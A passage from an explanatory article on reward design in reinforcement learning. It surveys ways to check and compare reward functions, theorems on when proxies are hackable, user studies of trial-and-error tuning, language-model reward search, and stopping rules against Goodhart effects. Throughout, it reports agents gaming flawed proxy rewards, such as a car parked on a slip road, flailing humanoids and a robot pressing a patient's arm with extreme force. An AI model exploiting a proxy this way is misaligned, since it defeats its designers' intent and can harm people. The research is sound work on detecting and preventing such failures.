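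*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, with a person's own judgements as the standard. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. All of them saw the returns of trajectories that an expert had compared in pairs, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on the final rewards from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other group.

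The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The average of 20 percent had a standard error of 20 points, which is what one would expect in a group of five if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Participants with the coefficient reported 30 percent less workload, yet they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The researchers therefore had a program learn the reward, using a smooth version of the coefficient as its target.

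A designer can also ask for comparisons between trajectories that nobody has run. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) describe each imagined trajectory by a few totals. For pandemic policy, one trajectory might have a long, strict lockdown and few critical cases, while another has looser rules and more cases. A person or a language model says which is better, and a program fits the reward's weights to the answers. They had first tried asking a language model to write the reward, but even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often gave a result no better aligned, as measured by the coefficient, than no description at all. The comparisons produced better rewards in their tests on lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway driving.

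### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true objective exists as a reward function, a designer can compare it directly with the proxy. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based hints changes the numbers but not the best policies. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that is unaffected by either change.

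EPIC first puts each reward R into a standard form. For a step from situation s to situation s′ by action a, this is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random situation, and M is the average of m over all situations. The formula removes hints such as a designer raising the potential of s. The reward for leaving s then falls, but so does m(s), and subtracting m(s) cancels the change.

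EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the standard forms differ only in scale and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

Comparing two rewards directly can reveal differences that don't show in a trained agent's behavior. In one grid world, two rewards had the same best policy as long as every move went where the agent intended. When the agent could slip, the best policy for one of them stayed further from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, even though agents trained without slipping would have behaved identically.

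The result depends on which steps are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show this. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gave more than the real goal did. They compared it with a reward that a program had learned from labelled examples:

| | Learned reward | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true reward, steps from random movement | 0.036 | 0.017 |
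| Distance, steps from an expert | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| Distance, steps from a mixture of the two | 0.026 | 0.397 |
| True return of an agent trained on it | −5.5 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the learned reward did when the comparison used only random or only expert movement, but the agent trained on Mirage did far worse. Random movement rarely reached the false goal, and the expert had no reason to go there. A mixture of the two revealed the problem because it got past the wall and then wandered.

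Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the proxy. The limit is useful only if the sample covers the steps that the best policies for both rewards would take, which a designer usually cannot know in advance. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, which means that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the standard form of EPIC also uses a learned reward's values for steps unlike any in its training data, where those values may be wrong.

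The main obstacle to checking a hand-written reward with EPIC is that the designer needs the true reward to compare it with, and a designer who had the true reward would normally train on it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards produced by different methods and placing more trust in larger clusters of similar rewards. Two designers could similarly write rewards independently and measure the distance between them. A large distance would show that at least one designer had made a mistake, but a small distance might only mean that both had overlooked the same thing.

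### Why no general certificate exists

Ideally, a check would certify that a proxy is safe to optimise, so that no increase in proxy return could ever lower the true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

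J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which have a higher true reward. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen's true reward of 1 is never enough to reverse a ranking based on the other two rooms.

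This is true only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also act at random, one policy might clean the attic with probability 0.1 and do nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores 0.1 under both the proxy and the true reward, while the second scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Allowing random behavior therefore makes the proxy hackable, because it now prefers the policy that is worse under the true reward.

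Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If the policy can change these frequencies slightly in every direction the environment allows, and the best direction differs between the two rewards, some small change will raise one return and lower the other. This argument needs only small changes, so the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a small margin of the best and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same result from a more general theorem that also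 covers errors in a simulator.

A general certificate could therefore approve a useful proxy only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Checking this requires knowing the true ranking, which the designer has not managed to write down.

A reward that is hackable under the theorem's definition will not necessarily lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts any reversal, however small, even between policies that training would never produce. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which are mostly harmless. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

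### What weaker guarantees allow

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, which can include every deterministic policy in a finite environment, each true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, stopping before any pair reverses order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. Because the construction starts from the true reward, a designer who does not know that reward cannot use it to find an unhackable proxy.

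Another approach compares only two policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability, because the agent's true reward can fall during training as long as it earns no less than the base policy.

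A designer can also tolerate small reversals. If the proxy and the true reward differ by at most δ at every step, their returns differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). Choosing the policy with the higher proxy return then lowers the true return by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points. But someone still has to show that the difference never exceeds δ, including in places like the lagoon.

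*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical check by considering only policies close to the one that training starts from. It studies learned rewards that score camera images of a robot. Many training methods penalize the policy for moving far from where it began. In theory, the best policy under this penalty produces each outcome at its original frequency multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. The designer can check this before training by running the initial policy.

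In one task, a robot had to open the middle drawer. The reward gave opening the wrong drawer almost as high a score as opening the correct one, and gave most other failures much lower scores. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. In a stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong object. Training raised the rate of this error from 20 to 69 percent in the predicted arrangement and did not increase it in the other two. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where the team used it.

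This is good evidence that a check before training can work, and the formula doesn't require a learned reward. But someone has to recognise the bad outcome as a separate category, and it has to appear in the initial runs. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent of runs before training. Suppose instead that a bad outcome happens once in 10,000 runs and scores 10β more than everything else. A sample of 500 runs would probably miss it. The formula multiplies its frequency relative to the rest by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so after training it would make up more than two-thirds of runs.

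## Revising a reward by trial and error

Most designers find out what is wrong with a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. They then edit the reward and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people at two large companies and two American universities who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92 percent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. The same practice appeared throughout the survey of self-driving research.

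To judge a reward, 18 of the 24 watched the agent after training, and 15 plotted a measure of its performance. Only two scored example trajectories, although this can be done without training an agent. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole and had edited the reward to close it. Thirteen had edited the reward because the agent stopped improving before it was good enough. People therefore edit the same formula both to correct which behavior it rewards and to make it easier to learn from.

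### The best reward to train on

Editing a reward to help the agent learn is not necessarily a mistake. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which a designer judges it. Fitness, F, is a score for the agent's whole history h, including its early mistakes. For a particular agent and a range of environments, the optimal reward is

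r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h) when the agent learns from r

This definition does not require r* to resemble F. To test whether it would, Singh and colleagues built a 6-by-6 grid called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with a probability of 10 percent at each later step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking increases fitness only by allowing the agent to eat.

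They tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Many of these beat every reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of only 0.04. With a much larger penalty, the agent spent less time thirsty but ate too seldom.

A second experiment put food in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes during that time, so the agent had already practised by the time food appeared.

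These rewards helped because the agents were still learning. An agent that already knew the best policy would not need hints about water or boxes. The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, so a reward tuned with one learning algorithm may work well only with that algorithm.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues measured the extent of this in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. A reward is four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is fed, which as a reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Muslimani and colleagues later tested their own coefficient in the same grid world.

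They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They did the same with four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards that people had written. The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's tau-b, where 0 means no relation.

| What changed | Rewards | Agreement between rankings |
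|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Knowing which rewards worked well in one setting was almost no help in choosing a reward for another. Agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in an average episode when the discount factor was 0.8, but for about 6 when it was 0.99. These averages include the early episodes, so a low figure can result from slow learning as well as from a wrong objective.

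The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the best in the search at a discount factor of 0.99, did well with all three discount factors. When Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times, it did at least as well at 0.8 and 0.5 as the rewards that had ranked first at those values in the search. It ignores thirst and equals the task metric multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted at every step. Because every episode has the same length, the same policy is best under both. Even so, with the higher learning rate it fell well behind the best reward for that setting. For two of the four algorithms, the task metric was the best of the 107 hand-written rewards.

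Tuning a reward by trial and error is also a problem for research that compares algorithms. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then runs a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival may do worse because the reward wasn't tuned for it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one for training that can be tuned separately for each algorithm.

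### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American research universities to solve the task. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the others were master's students or advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research, worked on its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had 55 minutes to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The screen plotted the task metric during training. The designers of the ten best agents would each get a $10 bonus. The first 12 people struggled with the 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

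Participants tried about four different rewards each. All but one added hints, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the task metric alone.

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. Fifteen of 22 people (68 percent) overfitted. This count leaves out eight others who had tried only one reward or had submitted one that was wrong even in the easiest layout. One person abandoned a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with one of the algorithms and submitted one that gave about 0.2.

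The 68 percent figure is probably too high. "Clearly" meant a difference of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of 4 steps per 200-step episode, and each participant could meet the condition in several ways. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46 percent) had overfitted.

The other main result does not depend on any learning algorithm. For each submitted reward, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy with full knowledge of the grid and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the task metric did. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did. The other 16 people (53 percent) had written a reward that failed to express the task in at least one layout.

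Each training run placed the food and water at random, so some participants may never have watched an agent in the hardest layout. Watching an agent can only reveal faults that occur in the situations it meets. Booth and colleagues see this as support for methods that treat a written reward as a clue to what the designer wants.

The study counted the rewards that worked as well as those that failed, so it gives a failure rate for people writing rewards with ordinary care. The rate comes from one small artificial task, and a professional with several weeks would probably do better. But that professional would also have to choose more than four numbers, often without seeing an exact task metric.

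### How a sensible ranking becomes a bad reward

Most participants (83 percent) chose their numbers by asking how good each condition was. One thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so assigned 1.0 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1.0 to being hungry and thirsty. The ranking is reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

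To see why, suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. The intended policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns and walk back, turning round early if thirst returns on the way. The chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. An average round trip, including those that turn back early, then looks like this:

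| Condition | Average steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking out, hungry but not thirsty | 6.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Eating | 3.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Walking back and drinking, hungry and thirsty | 7.1 | −1.0 | −7.1 |
| Whole trip | 17.1 | | −1.4 |

An agent that stays at the water is thirsty for at most a tenth of the time. It earns at least 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17 per step, or 2.9 over the same 17.1 steps. Training will therefore favour staying at the water, even though an agent that stays never eats. The task metric gives 3.9 for the trip and nothing for staying.

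Lowering the 0.3 to 0, so that the agent earns nothing for standing at the water, does not work either. The trip now earns −3.3 and staying earns −1.7, because the agent incurs most of the penalty for being hungry and thirsty on the walk back from the food. The participant had judged each condition correctly but had not considered how many steps the agent would spend in it.

Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards add up. One of them saw that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". The same person then submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

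### Language models in the loop

A loop of writing code, training an agent and reading graphs is a natural task for a language model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave it to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the program code of the environment, without any existing reward, and writes 16 rewards.
2. A training program trains an agent on each reward that runs and scores the agent with the task metric.
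3. The program keeps the best reward and records how each of its terms, and the task metric, changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this record and writes 16 revised rewards.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, which let them try up to 400 rewards for each task. They reported that Eureka's rewards beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. Their breakdown shows that the 83 percent includes ties. When they removed the record of individual terms, the average score fell by 28.6 percent on the nine tasks where they tested this.

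The comparison was unfair in both directions. Ma and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards, which probably held Eureka back, given the results from Hungry-Thirsty. But Eureka chose among hundreds of rewards using the same metric later used to grade it. When Eureka started from a human-written reward, it improved on that reward and did better than it had from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This fits the participants who ranked the four conditions sensibly but still got the numbers wrong.

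Many variants followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published methods in one program. In one example, a model using Eureka's method wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm learning to press a button. All eight passed BIRD's checks before training, which mainly catch faulty code, but the trained agents' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 percent. Though this was a single round on one task, it shows why these methods still train an agent on each reward before choosing one.

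The BIRD team also tested 30 features of such methods, such as giving the model advice on reward design or keeping a larger population of rewards. Only four clearly helped across tasks:

- showing the model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- scoring agents by task success
- keeping the version of each agent that earned the highest return at any point in training, instead of the final version

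The team tested each feature on at most nine tasks, so some of the other 26 may have small benefits.

For every method tested on ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards became slightly less like the benchmark's own over five rounds of editing, as measured by average EPIC distance. This distance had almost no relation to how well the agents did. That is expected if, as Singh and colleagues argue, a reward can be good to train on without resembling the one that defines the task. The BIRD team notes that most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

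### High scores for strange behaviour

An automated loop needs a score to optimize, and that score can also be wrong. Two members of the BIRD team watched clips of trained agents and rated how fully each agent completed its task and how naturally it moved. The clips included 67 policies for walking and crawling from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of these policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, the benchmark's own hand-written reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the clips showed the robots flailing.

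The ratings came from two members of the research team, so they are weak evidence of what people in general would think. The raters also gave the lowest naturalness rating in 70 of 73 cases on HumanoidBench, including to low-scoring policies, so the result does not show that a higher score makes movement worse. A separate test is more convincing. The team wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the nine trained policies, so the reference reward is at fault, whatever one thinks natural walking looks like.

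Another agent, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, enough to cause severe pain.

A person who watches the agent can correct some of this. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. The new agent ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the agent trained on Eureka's highest-scoring reward. Some newer methods replace the person with a model that rates images of the agent. In the BIRD study, such a model's ratings agreed with the human ratings on poor policies, but its ratings of the best policies were much further from the benchmark score. Revisions based on these ratings will therefore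 be least reliable when the agent is nearly good enough.

### Where tuned rewards have worked

Trial and error also produced GT Sophy, an agent that drives at a superhuman level in the video game Gran Turismo while following the standard rules of motorsport. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined GT Sophy's reward over time. The paper uses the agent as the standard that an automated reward-design loop should match.

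*MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that won a champion-level race using a single camera. Its reward has a term for progress towards the next gate, a bonus for passing through a gate and a penalty for letting the next gate leave the camera's view. A progress term usually rewards the reduction in distance since the last step, so the drone cannot gain reward by circling as the bicycle did. The team also varied the drone's physical properties at random between training episodes, around values measured in fast flight. They chose the amount of variation by weighing robustness against speed, so they had to tune more than the reward.

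*SkyDreamer* (2025), on another racing drone, reports that penalties for collisions hindered learning and brought no benefit, because a crash already ends the episode and stops all further reward. The researchers also changed what counts as a collision at take-off, because a real drone starts on a raised podium and the simulator does not model contact with it. Under the new rule, the drone learned to climb before flying towards the gate.

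Leaving out the collision penalty would be a serious mistake for a car with passengers. In a drone race, the main harm from a crash is that the drone misses the rest of the race, and the reward it loses already accounts for that. Racing also suits trial and error because passing gates quickly is close to the whole objective, a program can measure it exactly, and the team can test the result on a real track before the race. CoastRunners was also a race, but its agent was rewarded with points for hitting targets instead of for progress along the course.

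Even in racing, careful tuning may not be necessary. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones learned by racing each other in simulation, with a reward for winning and none for flying fast. They outperformed drones rewarded for progress along the track, especially on more complex tracks, and their policies transferred better to real drones. A reward for winning is normally hard to learn from, but when beginners race each other, one can win and earn the reward without flying well.

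## Training against a flawed reward and finding the fault

A reward that produces good behaviour in one agent can produce bad behaviour in a more capable one. Designers usually choose a proxy because it is correlated with what they want in the behaviour they have seen. When human drivers share a motorway, for example, average speed is high when people get to work quickly. But a learning algorithm also searches through behaviour that nobody has seen, and keeps whatever raises the proxy. Some of that behaviour, like the circling in CoastRunners, does nothing for the true objective. The more an agent can do and the longer it trains, the more likely it is to find such behaviour.

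### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: driving a few automated cars among human drivers, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and deliberately faulty proxies, nine in all. Some proxies gave the wrong weights to the right quantities. Others used the wrong concept, such as speed instead of travel time, and one had the wrong scope because it measured speed on only part of the road.

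They trained agents on the proxies using neural networks of different sizes, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of travel time | Concept | Sudden fall |
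| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Weights | No fall |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Fall, not sudden |

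The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. Wrong weights did less damage than wrong concepts. But Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so these results do not show how often reward functions written by ordinary designers fail.

Longer training and finer control over actions can also make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, putting too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

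Whether the insulin case counts as a failure depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. Agents with larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues used the expected cost to a patient with little money as the true objective, pricing an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At these prices, a treatment costs more than it saves if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units of insulin for each visit it prevents. *Correlated Proxies* reverses the roles in a similar task, with health as the true objective and a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin.

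### The car that stopped on the slip road

In the merging task, human-driven cars travel along a motorway while the agent's car approaches from a slip road. The agent observes the position and speed of its own car and the neighbouring cars, and sets its own car's acceleration. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars.

Agents with small networks merged, which slightly slowed the cars on the motorway. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the slip road and left it there. The motorway traffic then did not have to slow down, and because those cars greatly outnumbered the stationary one, the average speed rose. But the average journey became much longer, because the passengers in the stationary car were stuck.

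Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 28 metres per second and the average speed is 20 × 28 / 21, or about 26.7 metres per second, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. Over a kilometre, the 20 drivers save about 4.3 seconds each, or 86 seconds in total. Once the stationary car is delayed by more than that, total travel time is longer than if it had merged.

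A faulty proxy does not always conflict with the true objective. In one Riverraid test, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks steered better, so they shot less but survived much longer. Their scores rose because the game also awards points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned a high proxy reward.

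Results from weaker agents cannot reliably show which of these outcomes to expect. Suppose a team trains larger and larger networks on the merging task. As long as every agent merges, better driving can raise the average speed and shorten journeys, and a line fitted to the results predicts that both trends will continue. But no agent in the sample has stopped on the slip road, so the results don't show how stopping would affect journey times. Training favours whichever strategy earns more of the hand-written reward, so a small gain in ability can make an agent switch from merging to stopping, and the true reward then drops suddenly.

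Pan and colleagues call such switches phase transitions. They conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, and that researchers also need ways to detect new behaviour in a network before it dominates.

Training on a proxy reward can lower the true reward even when the two are strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues ran each agent 30 times and compared the proxy and true returns of the runs. The correlation was usually positive, even where training on the proxy had lowered the true reward. Of the cases they examined, only the merging task with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation.

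### When more training starts to do harm

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. As in the proof by Skalse and colleagues, a policy's return is a weighted sum of its action frequencies. The environment limits which frequencies are possible, so the available policies fill a region with flat sides and corners.

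A simplified example needs only two dimensions. An agent has an hour to divide between two jobs. It spends a fraction x of the hour on the first job and y on the second, so x + y cannot exceed 1. The true reward is 2x + y, but the proxy is x + 2y. If the agent starts idle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, training goes like this:

| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
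|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

While the agent has idle time, more work on either job raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once it is working the full hour, it can raise the proxy reward only by moving time from the first job to the second, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. It treats each reward as an arrow, here (2, 1) for the true reward and (1, 2) for the proxy, and uses the angle θ between them. Training should stop when the next stretch satisfies

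(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

In the example, θ is about 37 degrees and the right-hand side is 0.6 × √5, or 1.34. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. The second would gain only 0.71, so training stops when the hour is full, just before the true reward starts to fall.

The rule protects against every possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, and for many of them it stops training too early. If the true reward were −0.4x + 2.2y, which makes the same angle with the proxy on the other side, further training would have raised it from 1.33 to 2.2.

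Karwowski and colleagues tested this on 30,400 combinations of environments and randomly generated rewards, mostly in small grids and other artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The guarantee depends on a correct upper limit for θ. If the designer sets the limit too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. The designer must also estimate the policy's action frequencies, which takes a lot of work in a large environment. The rule gives the best worst-case stopping point only if each stretch of training gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. Otherwise the rule is still safe, but may stop at a worse point. A designer who can occasionally measure the true objective can estimate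 θ, but could also use those measurements to check directly whether the true objective has started to fall.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* limits how far the policy can move from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r, greater than zero, over the steps that the base policy takes. If we measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations, then

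true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing each step's frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, averaging this ratio over the new policy's steps, and subtracting 1.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If D = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If D = 4, the formula gives (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so a policy that does so has a very large D. If the new policy takes a step that the base policy never takes, the formula gives no guarantee.

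The team then modified the proxy reward by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table shows the true reward in three tasks. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
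| Proxy with a penalty for different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty for different situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty that included situations achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task. Penalising only differences in actions did not help in the insulin task. An agent can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that every action looks normal, and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

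These results are for the best of several penalty strengths. A designer without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength another way, and the theoretical value depends on r, which the designer may not know. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against the worst possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. It reports better worst-case results in five environments, but also needs a value for r.

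### Is the reward or the learning at fault?

The following steps can help a designer find out why a trained agent behaves badly:

1. Record the task metric separately from the reward throughout training. If the return rises while the metric falls, the reward is the likely cause. If both stay low, the agent may simply not have learned.
2. Take a run with the unwanted behaviour and change as little as possible to make it acceptable. In the merging task, this would be the same traffic with the car joining the motorway.
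3. Calculate the return of both runs, using the discount factor from training. If the corrected run scores higher, the agent has not maximised its reward, so the learning is at fault. If the bad run scores higher, the reward is probably at fault.

The last two steps extend the loophole check of Knox and colleagues. The conclusion about the reward is only probable, because another acceptable run might score higher than both.

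*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a tool for teaching reinforcement learning, gives an example in which these two faults look identical. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and should reach the opposite corner, which is eight steps away and gives a reward of 10. Other steps give a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Two pits each lie four steps from the start, and falling into either ends the episode. The default reward for a pit is −10, but students can change it.

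With a pit reward of R, walking straight into a pit returns 0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²), or 0.857R − 0.285. Walking straight to the goal returns 6.38. The two returns are equal when R is 7.774, so above that value the best policy is to seek a pit.

| Pit reward | Return for the pit | Return for the goal | Best policy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit |
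| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit |

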